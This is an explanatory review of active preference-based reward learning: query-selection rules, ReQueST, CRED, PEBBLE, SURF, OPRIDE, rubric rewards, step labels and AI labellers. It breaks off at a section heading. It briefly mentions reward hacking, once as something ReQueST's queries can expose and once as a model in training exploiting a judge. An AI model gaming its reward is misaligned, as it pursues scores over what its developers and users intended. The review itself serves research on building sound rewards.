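The sum runs over the candidate rewards R. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) explains that the program calculates how much each of the two possible answers to a query would remove, then picks the query for which the smaller amount is largest. That way, it makes progress whichever answer the person gives.

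The third rule picks the query with the highest expected information gain, and the fourth looks at how much better the agent would act after hearing the answer. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, write this expected improvement as:

value = E[V(π_informed) − V(π_ignorant)]

V is a policy's expected return, and E is an average over possible environments and rewards, weighted by the probabilities the program assigns them. If the rug penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 3 points per cell, the robot goes round the rug and gets 4 points. If the owner picked the short path in a comparison, the probability of a zero penalty would rise to 98% and the robot would cross the rug, for an expected return of 5.9. If the owner picked the long path, the robot would still go round and get 4 points. On average, the question is worth 0.84 points per run.

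The table shows the scores of three queries under all four rules. For the first rule, the two possible penalties serve as an ensemble of two models.

| Pair shown to the owner | Gap between the models' predictions | Smaller volume removed | Expected information gain | Expected improvement per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long path and short path | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.66 bits | 0.84 points |
| Long path and a 5-step path over one rug cell | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.30 bits | 0.49 points |
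| The long path, twice | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 points |

Three of the rules favour the original pair. The 5-step path differs from the long one by only 1 or 2 points, so the owner's answer would be less reliable.

Information gain and expected improvement can also favour different questions. If the program knew that the penalty was either 3 or 30 points, finding out which would provide 1 bit of information, but the robot would go round the rug in both cases. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that choosing questions by information gain wastes some of them on such distinctions. Their method treats rewards as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour, and it outperformed information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a language task.

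*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies a similar idea to medicine. Clinicians compare possible outcomes for patients, and the program chooses the comparisons that are most informative about which treatment is better for those patients, without trying to learn the clinicians' other preferences.

Expected improvement is closest to what a designer wants, but computing it exactly requires finding the best policy after every possible answer to every possible query. Reddy and colleagues consider this intractable for realistic tasks, so most systems use a rule that takes less computation.

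### Questions nobody can answer

Volume removal gave its highest score to two copies of the same clip. The volumes removed by the two answers add up to 1, so the smaller one cannot exceed 0.5, and identical clips reach that limit. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (*Asking Easy Questions*, 2019) prove a similar result for a version of the rule that averages over the answers. They conclude that volume removal works in practice because the search for the best query usually gets stuck on a different query.

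Nearly identical clips cause the same problem. In the paper's example, a robot knows only that a person wants it to move at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would split the possibilities in half, but nobody could see the difference, so the person would be guessing and the robot couldn't predict the answer.

Information gain avoids such questions because it subtracts the labeller's uncertainty about the answer from the program's. For two copies of a clip, this gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the long path and the 5-step path, it gives 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits. The rule therefore favours questions that the program can't predict the answer to but the labeller can answer with confidence.

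Bıyık and colleagues first tested the two rules on simulated users in four tasks. Information gain led to faster learning in all four. Users also made fewer mistakes with it than with the other rule, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than when questions were chosen at random.

Fifteen people tested the two rules, information gain and volume removal, in driving and object-tossing simulations, and 12 tested them with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. People found the information gain questions easier in every task. In both simulations, they were also less likely to report that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from information gain. The study didn't include random questions, so it shows only that information gain improves on volume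 removal.

The same paper gives a rule for when to stop. The designer has to choose a cost in bits for each question, which can depend on how long it takes to answer or how many similar ones the person has already seen. The program stops when no question's expected information gain exceeds its cost. If each question about the rug had a cost of 0.4 bits, the program would ask about the original pair once and then stop, because no further question about these paths would have an expected gain above 0.33 bits.

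### Building a question from scratch

A program that chooses from recorded clips can't ask about anything the agent has never done. Sadigh and colleagues instead computed new trajectories for a simulated car, choosing each pair for the most useful comparison. Their method learned faster than methods that chose questions passively or didn't construct their own. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* saves time by generating several queries at once. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) also constructs queries, aiming for informative ones that people can still answer confidently.

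With ReQueST, the method of Reddy and colleagues, a person can judge imagined behaviour before the agent tries it:

1. The program collects trajectories without a labeller, for example by having the agent act at random. From these it learns to predict where runs start and what each action leads to.
2. It uses these predictions to construct a new trajectory.
3. The labeller marks each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
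4. The program retrains an ensemble of reward models on all the labels and returns to step 2 until the labeller is satisfied.
5. The agent plans its actions using the learned reward.

In step 2, the program looks for the trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ × ln p(τ), where p(τ) measures how realistic the trajectory is and λ sets how much realism matters. J takes four forms, each of which produces its own queries. The first favours trajectories on which the reward models disagree, and the second favours trajectories unlike any that the labeller has seen. The third favours high predicted rewards, which can expose reward hacking before the agent does it. The fourth favours low predicted rewards, to collect more examples of danger.

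Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated labellers. In a navigation task, the agent trained in the corner near its goal and was tested from the opposite corner, close to a trap. ReQueST could simulate the agent in the trap and ask the labeller about it. The resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Methods that asked only about the agent's actual behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed in 75% of tests.

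The researchers designed this task so that only imagined behaviour would reveal the danger. It therefore shows what the method can do rather than how often people would need it. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game with no such difference between training and testing. There it clearly outperformed random imagined trajectories too, which suggests that choosing the queries helped, in addition to imagining them.

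How realistic the queries should be depends on the task. In the navigation task, the program had to ignore realism to place the agent in the trap. In the racing game, strictly realistic trajectories worked best. A human labeller might also struggle to judge an impossible picture of a road. Imagining danger doesn't remove all the risk, because an agent that explores at random in step 1 may encounter real hazards. However, the program can reuse what it learns there for later tasks.

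### Changing the room as well as the path

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the program design the environment for each question, so that people can also judge behaviour in situations that don't occur in their own surroundings. The program proposes a layout, samples several candidate rewards and computes the best trajectory under each. It then finds the pair of trajectories with the highest expected information gain and uses the result to propose a better layout. For the rug robot, it could design a room with a rug in the way, then show the best path for an owner who minds the robot crossing the rug and the best path for one who doesn't.

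In simulations with 10 artificial users, the correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for a delivery robot. A method that compared variations on the agent's current best behaviour levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the environment design or the trajectories based on candidate rewards reduced accuracy or slowed learning.

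Tung and colleagues then asked 25 people to answer six questions per task with each of three methods. To check the learned reward, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics.

| Method | Median correlation, table task | Median correlation, delivery task | Workload (lower is better) | Ease of choosing, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
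| Random behaviour in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Variations on the current best behaviour | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

CRED's lead over random behaviour was not statistically significant in the table task. In the simulated delivery task, random behaviour in random environments also led to accuracy similar to CRED's, perhaps because those robots didn't have to reach the goal and so took more varied paths. Artificial users could judge these paths perfectly, but people found them hard to interpret.

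### Which kind of answer to ask for

The program can also choose the kind of answer it requests. Jeon and colleagues propose calculating the expected information gain for each kind and choosing the one with the highest gain, after subtracting any difference in the time or effort required. For the rug robot's first question, the program would request a comparison.

The most useful type of question can depend on how much the agent has already learned. Jeon and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where the reward depended on three features, using simulated people who made no mistakes. At each of 10 steps, the program requested either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever would leave fewer candidate rewards. Demonstrations were more useful early on, but their benefit soon levelled off. Comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning. Using both gave better results than demonstrations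 alone and took fewer answers than comparisons alone.

This supports a procedure that other researchers had already chosen by hand. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the robot starts with demonstrations and then chooses comparisons to refine what it has learned. However, Jeon and colleagues counted the number of answers, not the time each one took. If a demonstration takes several times as long as a comparison, the best time to switch to comparisons would be earlier.

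### Asking about what the person taught badly

Demonstrations can also mislead the program about which questions it still needs to ask. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about a nearby laptop. The robot may infer that the laptop doesn't matter.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) detect gaps in what demonstrations teach a robot by measuring how much each feature varies between them. If a cup is always upright but its distance from a laptop changes every time, the person probably wasn't controlling the distance. To judge how much variation is normal, the program simulates demonstrators who do and don't care about each feature. A language model filters out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that take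 them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward better than random requests or further demonstrations without guidance.

But this puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the same team's follow-up, uses comparisons instead. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have almost no effect. Most of its uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so the usual information gain rule picks questions about them. The robot also tells the person to focus on those features when comparing the clips.

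The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, with one or two poorly taught features. On average, the corrected starting point improved the robot's reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active querying. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions in one set-up. If the program wrongly flagged a well-taught feature, it discarded good information and had to relearn it.

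Explanations helped at first but could do harm later. When only one feature was poorly taught, performance peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. Someone who looks only at the distance to a laptop can't teach the robot how to weigh that distance against the tilt of a cup.

Twelve people then tried the coffee task with and without the corrected starting point, and with and without explanations. Each time, they answered ten questions about each of two poorly taught features. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made questions easier and reduced the workload, although participants didn't clearly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. The researchers supplied the correct list of poorly taught features, so this study didn't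 test whether the program could find them itself.

Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of 12 other people who had physically guided a robot arm in the earlier study. Choosing between clips was much less physically demanding, averaging 3.8 compared with 31.7 for demonstrations, but there is little evidence that it took less mental effort. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance.

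### When asking competes with acting

Krueger and colleagues study an agent that, at each step, chooses an action and decides whether to observe the resulting reward at a fixed cost c. Its objective is the sum of all its rewards, observed or not, minus the total cost of its observations.

In the simplest case, the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown average payouts, and can pay to see the result of each choice. Trying a machine that seems worse is pointless unless the agent pays. The best strategy is to observe for a while and then stop for good. If observing isn't worth the cost in one round, it will be worth even less in the next, when the agent knows no more and has fewer rounds left to use the information.

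Telling two similar machines apart takes many observations, and each one carries the same penalty however small the difference between the machines. In the worst case, the agent's losses over n rounds grow in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when observations carry no penalty. Over a million rounds, these terms are 10,000 and 1,000, before multiplying by constants.

An agent that considers only the next observation tends to stop too early. Suppose the rug robot is 97% sure that the rug penalty is 3 points per cell. If the owner picked the short path in a comparison, the probability that the rug is harmless would rise from 3% to 60%, but the robot would still go round. A second, independent answer like this would raise it to 99%, and the robot would start to cross. The first question therefore has no value by itself, though two together might be worth asking. The stopping rule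 of Bıyık and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures information in bits, and an answer can provide information without changing the agent's behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that looks further ahead. The agent estimates the number of observations, m, that it would take to change its mind about the best machine. It pays for another look only if:

c × m < α × (expected loss from settling on the current favourite)

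The constant α sets how willing the agent is to give up points for observations. If each observation carries a 2-point penalty and the agent would need 10 observations to change its mind, then with α = 1 it keeps observing only while it expects to lose more than 20 points by settling on its current choice. In simulations with penalties of 2 and 50 points, this rule never quite beat the best alternative but was more robust to changes in the penalty.

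In tasks with many states, the researchers estimate separately how much knowing each reward would improve the policy. Rewards that the agent will receive whatever it does are not worth asking about. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position can't help the agent choose a move. In a corridor that forks at the far end, the agent should ask only about the states after the fork. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes the opposite case, where the fork comes first. The agent should then observe every reward, because they all affect which branch is better.

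### Looking for behaviour worth asking about

An agent can also act in ways that lead to better questions. In *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent simulates possible trajectories and scores each one by its predicted reward plus bonuses for uncertainty, which depend on how much its models disagree about the reward, the effects of its actions and expected later returns. It takes the first action of the best trajectory and then plans again. To choose queries, it searches all the stored behaviour for pairs with high predicted rewards and high uncertainty. Once it has used its budget of questions, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

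UBP2 averaged a 76.1% success rate on 10 simulated robot-arm tasks, with answers generated from the true reward. A version without the bonuses or the query rule averaged 62.6%. These averages cover all of training, so a method scored higher if it learned sooner. With the bonuses but not the query rule, the average was 69.3%, so choosing better questions accounted for about half of the improvement.

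Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward lowered the average only to 75.5% and raised success in a door-opening task from 70.7% to 84.5%. Results varied widely between runs, and the tests of individual parts used only five runs per task, so the evidence is stronger for the whole system than for any one bonus.

### When random questions do just as well

Choosing queries carefully doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues' ablations suggested that selecting queries by disagreement worsened performance on some tasks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random selection using several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Active selection was clearly better with three of them, including ensembles. It didn't help with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network,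 and made no significant difference with the paper's own method.

Uncertainty estimates can be especially poor at the start, when the program has few answers. Reddy and colleagues included a preference for unfamiliar trajectories partly for this reason. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with human comparisons of chatbot replies. Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked less well than the paper's own rule early on but eventually caught up. Another rule, D-optimal design, did well at first but then improved little. The paper's rule combines elements of both, and the reward model trained on the pairs it chose consistently predicted people's choices best. The test measured the reward model's accuracy and didn't show whether a chatbot trained on it would be better.

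In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, with AI systems judging the responses. Choosing pairs actively gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of querying and training took about 20 times as long. They think a pretrained model's responses are already so varied and relevant that random pairs contain plenty of information.

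The active method first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then picked the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward. The model is most confident of the answer for these pairs, so they would usually rank low on information gain. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this rule but weaker evidence against choosing by information gain.

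Active selection sometimes made training more stable. With the small model Gemma-2B and one of the judges, random selection lowered scores on general ability tests by 9.55 points on average, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the scores barely changed. The difference was much smaller for stronger models.

The AI judges also supplied the answers, so there was little human time to save. A clinician's comparison, by contrast, costs far more than the computing time needed to choose it. A robot may need a carefully constructed question to learn about a danger that random clips would almost never show.

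## How can a few expert answers guide a whole training run?

An expert can answer only a small number of questions, however well a program chooses them, while a training run may contain millions of steps. Some methods apply each answer to more of the agent's experience. Others ask the expert for the criteria behind the answers and have a language model apply those criteria to everything the agent produces.

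### Explore first, then relabel

At the start of training, an agent acts almost at random. A labeller who compares two clips of a robot twitching on the floor has little basis for choosing between them, and the answer reveals little about walking. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the agent explore before the labeller answers any questions. During this phase, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, equal to the logarithm of the distance from its current state to the k-th nearest state it has already visited. After 10,000 steps, the agent has produced varied behaviour for the labeller to compare.

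PEBBLE also reuses old experience. The algorithms that Christiano and colleagues chose learn from recent steps and then discard them, so they need a lot of practice. PEBBLE stores every step and trains on it repeatedly, but the stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. In the earlier example with boards, tiles and a rug, the learned reward for a tile was −0.50 after the owner's first answer and 0.38 after the third. If the program kept the old rewards, the agent would learn from contradictory rewards for the same step. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step after each change to the reward model. This takes some computing time but no human time, and it lets the agent apply each new answer to all its stored experience.

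Lee and colleagues first tested PEBBLE with a simulated labeller that answered according to the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE's agents matched agents trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. The researchers also rebuilt the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer algorithm, but even with 2,100 comparisons, its agents performed worse than agents trained by the same algorithm on the true reward. On a four-legged robot, relabelling improved the results considerably and exploration improved them further.

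Lee and colleagues then answered the questions themselves, for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with only 50 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Both teams judged the backflips by eye, so nobody knows whether they were equally good. In another test, a two-legged robot earned the maximum score from a hand-written reward by walking on one leg. When Lee and colleagues trained it with 200 of their own comparisons instead, it walked on both legs.

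### Letting the reward model add labels

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds two techniques to PEBBLE. In the first, the reward model predicts which clip a labeller would choose in pairs that nobody has compared. If the predicted probability of that choice is at least 99%, or 99.9% on some tasks, the program trains on the prediction as if it were a real answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the clips' predicted returns must differ by at least 4.6 points to reach 99% and 6.9 points to reach 99.9%.

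The second technique cuts a shorter clip from each of the two that the labeller compared and assumes the labeller would give the same answer for the shorter pair. The two shortened clips have the same length because the model compares sums of rewards.

In a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF matched training on the true reward after 400 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed about 2,500. SURF matched training on the true reward in four of six robot-arm tasks. All the answers came from a simulated labeller that made no mistakes.

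The reward model's own labels contain no new information about what the labeller wants. They help by pushing the model towards clear and consistent predictions on similar clips, but they can also entrench a mistake. Suppose the rug robot's model has wrongly learned from one answer that long paths are better in general. If it is confident enough, it will label more long paths as better, and training on those labels will strengthen the error. Park and colleagues found that lowering the confidence threshold to 95% reduced performance on a walking task. Shortened clips can also mislead the model. If the robot steps on the rug only at the end of a clip, a shortened version may leave out the reason for the owner's answer.

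### Starting from recordings

In offline preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded behaviour instead of practising. The recordings have no rewards attached, and an expert compares some of their segments. The program fits a reward model to the expert's answers, uses it to score all the recordings and trains a policy on the scored recordings.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) guides a whole training run with ten comparisons per task. It chooses pairs whose answers should reveal the most about the best policy. When its estimates of an action's value disagree strongly, it lowers the discount factor for that step from 0.99 to 0.7, so that uncertain later rewards have little influence. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value at 0.99 but only 3% at 0.7. On ten robot-arm tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, compared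 with 57.0 for the next best method.

Ten comparisons convey at most 10 bits, just enough to pick one item out of 1,024. Each of these tasks had 1,000 recorded trajectories, 50 of which came from a slightly noisy version of a program written to solve the task. The answers therefore only had to point the learning program towards trajectories that already showed how to push a block or pull a lever.

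The recordings alone can account for most of an agent's score. Yang, Hu and colleagues also trained agents with a reward of zero for every step. On the pushing task, these agents scored 57.5, almost as high as the 59.1 achieved with OPRIDE, because offline algorithms tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour. On a sweeping task, the score was 29.0 with zero rewards and 78.5 with OPRIDE, so the ten answers mattered there. More answers often helped. In a hammering task, the score rose from 50.3 with 10 comparisons to 75.9 with 20, and then only to 79.9 with 100.

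In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe FB-PbRL, a method that learns from the recordings which states each action tends to lead to later, before using any answers. For the rug robot, the program would learn from recordings alone that the short path takes 4 steps and crosses 2 rug cells. The path's return is therefore 6 − 2p, where p is the penalty per rug cell, and the program needs the owner's answers only to find p. In the real system, a list of up to a few hundred numbers replaces p. The program adjusts these numbers to fit the comparisons and then fine-tunes what it learned from the recordings.

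With 2,000 simulated comparisons, FB-PbRL outperformed five other offline methods on average in all four groups of tasks. On the four-legged robot, cutting the number of comparisons to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%. The method also kept its lead there when the researchers reversed 20% of the answers, which lowers the maximum information in each answer from 1 bit to 0.28 bits. But it scored just 6 points out of 1,000 when an agent had to reach a corner that rarely appeared in the recordings, and comparing more of the existing clips can't make up for behaviour that the recordings don't contain.

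| Method | Comparisons | Labeller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 1,400 | Simulated | Matched training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks |
| PEBBLE | 50 to 200 | The researchers | Taught a backflip, a leg wave and a natural walk, judged by eye |
| SURF | 400 | Simulated | Matched training on the true reward in the window task |
| OPRIDE | 10 | Simulated | Averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks |
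| OPRIDE | 50 per game from each of 15 people | People who play games | Beat four other methods in five Atari games |
| FB-PbRL | 2,000 | Simulated | Averaged 571 to 847 out of 1,000 in four groups of tasks, compared with 254 to 631 for the best rival in each |
| FB-PbRL | Existing collections | People | Came first in two of three robot-hand and robot-arm tasks, once by a narrow margin |

The lowest count in the table comes from a labeller that never makes mistakes. When OPRIDE's developers used human labellers, they collected up to 750 answers per game, so they haven't shown that ten human answers would be enough.

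### Stating the criteria once

An expert who prefers one medical answer to another usually knows why, but a comparison records only the preference, so the reward model has to infer the reason from many other comparisons. A rubric records the reasons directly, as a list of weighted criteria like a teacher's marking scheme.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such lists into a training signal. A language model acting as judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

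reward = Σ wⱼ × cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

One of their examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total requirement of 780 units (milliequivalents). The reference answer recommends giving only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient. The table applies three of the rubric's seven criteria to three invented responses. Response A recommends the full 780 units at once, B recommends 150 without showing the calculation, and C meets all three criteria.

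| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why a partial dose is safer | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 5/14 = 0.36 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 14/14 = 1.00 |

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages for the three responses above are −1.18, −0.09 and 1.27, so the model becomes more likely to answer like C and much less likely to answer like A. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt.

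They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge gives an overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge gives an overall score after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
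| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric each raised the score by about 8 points, and using both raised it by 12. In these runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This generally worked better than adding up the weights, although adding them up makes it easier to see why a response scored badly.

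HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. In the main experiments, the same language model supplied the training rewards and marked the test responses. GPQA-Diamond is a fairer check because it is a multiple-choice science test with known answers. Training with rubrics beat training with overall scores by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

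### How often is once?

Doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, or nearly ten for each. A short generic rubric with criteria such as "the response is concise" would take far less work, but Gunjal and colleagues found in *Rubrics as Rewards* that it did worse because it missed what mattered in each case. In open-ended medicine, experts therefore have to write criteria for each question rather than once per training run. This is why language models wrote most of the rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*, working from reference answers.

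A single rubric can be enough if every prompt poses the same kind of problem. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, including keeping the question's meaning (0.35) and adding terms that narrow the search (0.25). Before using the rubric, they compared the scores a judge gave with it to the experts' grades. The training set had 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, so criteria drawn from about 100 graded examples shaped the reward for roughly 630,000 rewrites.

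The full reward combined the rubric score with a measure of how well the search found passages containing the answer. After training with it, the top three results included the answer for 74.0% of questions, compared with 71.9% when the team searched with the original question. Training with a simple hit-or-miss reward led to 68.0%, worse than using the original question. GRPO learns nothing from a group of rewrites that all get the same reward, and if each rewrite has a 10% chance of success, all eight in a group fail 43% of the time. Before training, rewrites in the same group received different scores in only 6.5% of groups with the hit-or-miss reward, compared with about 44% with the reward that included the rubric.

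Finer grading alone was not enough. A graded search measure without the rubric distinguished between rewrites in 41.4% of groups, yet the trained model's rewrites did no better than the original questions. The experts' criteria therefore seem to account for the gain, which was only about 2 points. The test used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so the reward still relied partly on an answer key. Bansal and colleagues developed the method for fields such as finance, where there may be no such key.

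### Is a rubric a hand-written reward function?

A rubric has the form of a hand-written reward function. It is a rule that gives the agent a number, and a person or a language model chose its criteria and weights in advance. It can therefore fail by leaving something out, as the rug robot's reward did. For example, a response that meets all three bicarbonate criteria but also tells the patient to stop taking an unrelated heart medicine still scores 1.00.

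Rubrics can include criteria for avoiding known mistakes, but someone has to foresee those mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that language models are poor at anticipating which errors will matter, and that this often takes human experience.

A rubric still avoids some of the difficulties of a conventional reward function. No programmer could write code that reliably detects whether a response explains why a partial dose is safer, but a language model can usually detect this. A rubric for one question also has to cover far fewer situations than a reward for a household robot. And because each response gets a single score, the rubric's author doesn't have to foresee how rewards will add up over a run, which many of the experts Booth and colleagues studied got wrong. A judge that gives an overall score might even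 detect the dangerous advice about the heart medicine. But part of the reward function is now inside the judge, where nobody can inspect it and a model in training may learn to exploit it.

Comparisons generated from written criteria can also be mistaken for human preferences. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, train robots to move through crowds using comparisons that a program generates from fixed rules. A segment without a collision beats one with a collision. If the two are equal on collisions, the one that makes more progress towards the goal wins, and time spent too close to pedestrians weakens or strengthens the preference. The program then fits a reward model to these comparisons in the usual way. The designer doesn't have to choose a reward for every step, but no person has judged the robot's behaviour. If people dislike a robot that cuts between two friends who are talking,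 the comparisons can't show this unless the robot also gets too close to them.

### Marking every step of an argument

A language model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark the individual steps of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right, then used each to choose the best of many attempted solutions. The reward model trained on step labels chose a solution with the right answer for 78% of a sample of competition problems, compared with 72% for the other.

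The researchers used about 800,000 step labels, covering 75,000 solutions. If each label took 20 seconds, that would be about 4,400 hours of work. Labels on final answers took no human time, because a program could compare each answer with the known one. Step labels do contain more information. In a ten-step solution, finding the first mistake or confirming that there is none can provide up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, while a label on the final answer provides at most 1 bit. But in mathematics, a developer can get as many final-answer labels as computing time allows.

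Later methods therefore try to label steps without people. A program can have the model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed from step 4 but none from step 5, step 5 is probably wrong. Other systems train a language model to reason about each step before judging it. Gunjal and colleagues note that both approaches improve performance but that labelling remains costly.

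For mathematics and code, many developers now reward only correct final answers and passed tests. Rubrics can bring some attention back to the reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps even when the final answer is correct. It also reports that combining automatic checks on questions with known answers and rubrics on open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. An expert can write a criterion such as "does not assume what it sets out to prove" once, whereas Lightman's labellers had to find every instance of the error.

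### When a model replaces the labeller

Developers can also ask a language model which of two responses is better and train on its answer as if a person had given it. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, gave the model a short list of written principles to guide these comparisons. With this method, a training run is no longer limited by how many answers people can give, but developers still need to check how closely the model's answers match an expert's.

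Like people, AI labellers differ in how they use rating scales. When Bansal and colleagues had two language models score the same set of answers, one gave an average of 0.64 and the other 0.85. Both models still ranked every system trained with the rubric above the one trained without it. They disagreed only about the order of the three rubric versions, whose results were almost the same. As with human labellers, the models' rankings were more consistent than their scores.

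In medicine, AI labellers compare well with experts at writing criteria. Model-written rubrics led to a score of 35.9% in the HealthBench test, slightly above the 34.8% for human-written ones. The model writing the rubrics had seen a reference answer, so it was partly restating expertise already put into words. Without reference answers, rubrics from different language models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. Rubrics also helped judges tell good medical answers from altered versions of them, and the smallest judges benefited most.

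Models do much worse when the expertise is hard to put into words. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs that the researchers judged with strong confidence. An experienced researcher would agree with these judgements an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

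A model that guessed would score 50% on average, and on 92 pairs its score would usually fall between 40% and 60%. Fable 5's result is therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, while the human result is clearly better. The gap is larger when measured in information. A labeller who is right 77% of the time conveys up to 0.22 bits per comparison, and one who is right 60% of the time conveys up to 0.03. Seven or eight of the model's answers would carry as much information as one of the researcher's, but only if the model's mistakes were independent. A model that misjudges one kind of proposal will probably misjudge the next one like it, so collecting more of its answers may not help.

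A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might have raised both scores, so the 17-point gap is better evidence about quick judgements than about careful ones.

Models can match experts at writing medical rubrics but still be worse than them at judging research. A developer who wants a model to stand in for experts therefore has to test it against them on the kind of question it will answer in their place. Bansal and colleagues did this with their 100 graded examples before training began.

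## What goes wrong when people judge badly or are modelled wrongly?

A developer who tests a language model against experts assumes that the experts are right and that the training program interprets their answers correctly. But people may misjudge what the agent did, and the program may use a wrong model of how people arrive at their answers, and so learn the wrong reward from sound judgements. Even when the answers are good, an agent that trains for long enough can find behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly.

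### Do people compare returns?

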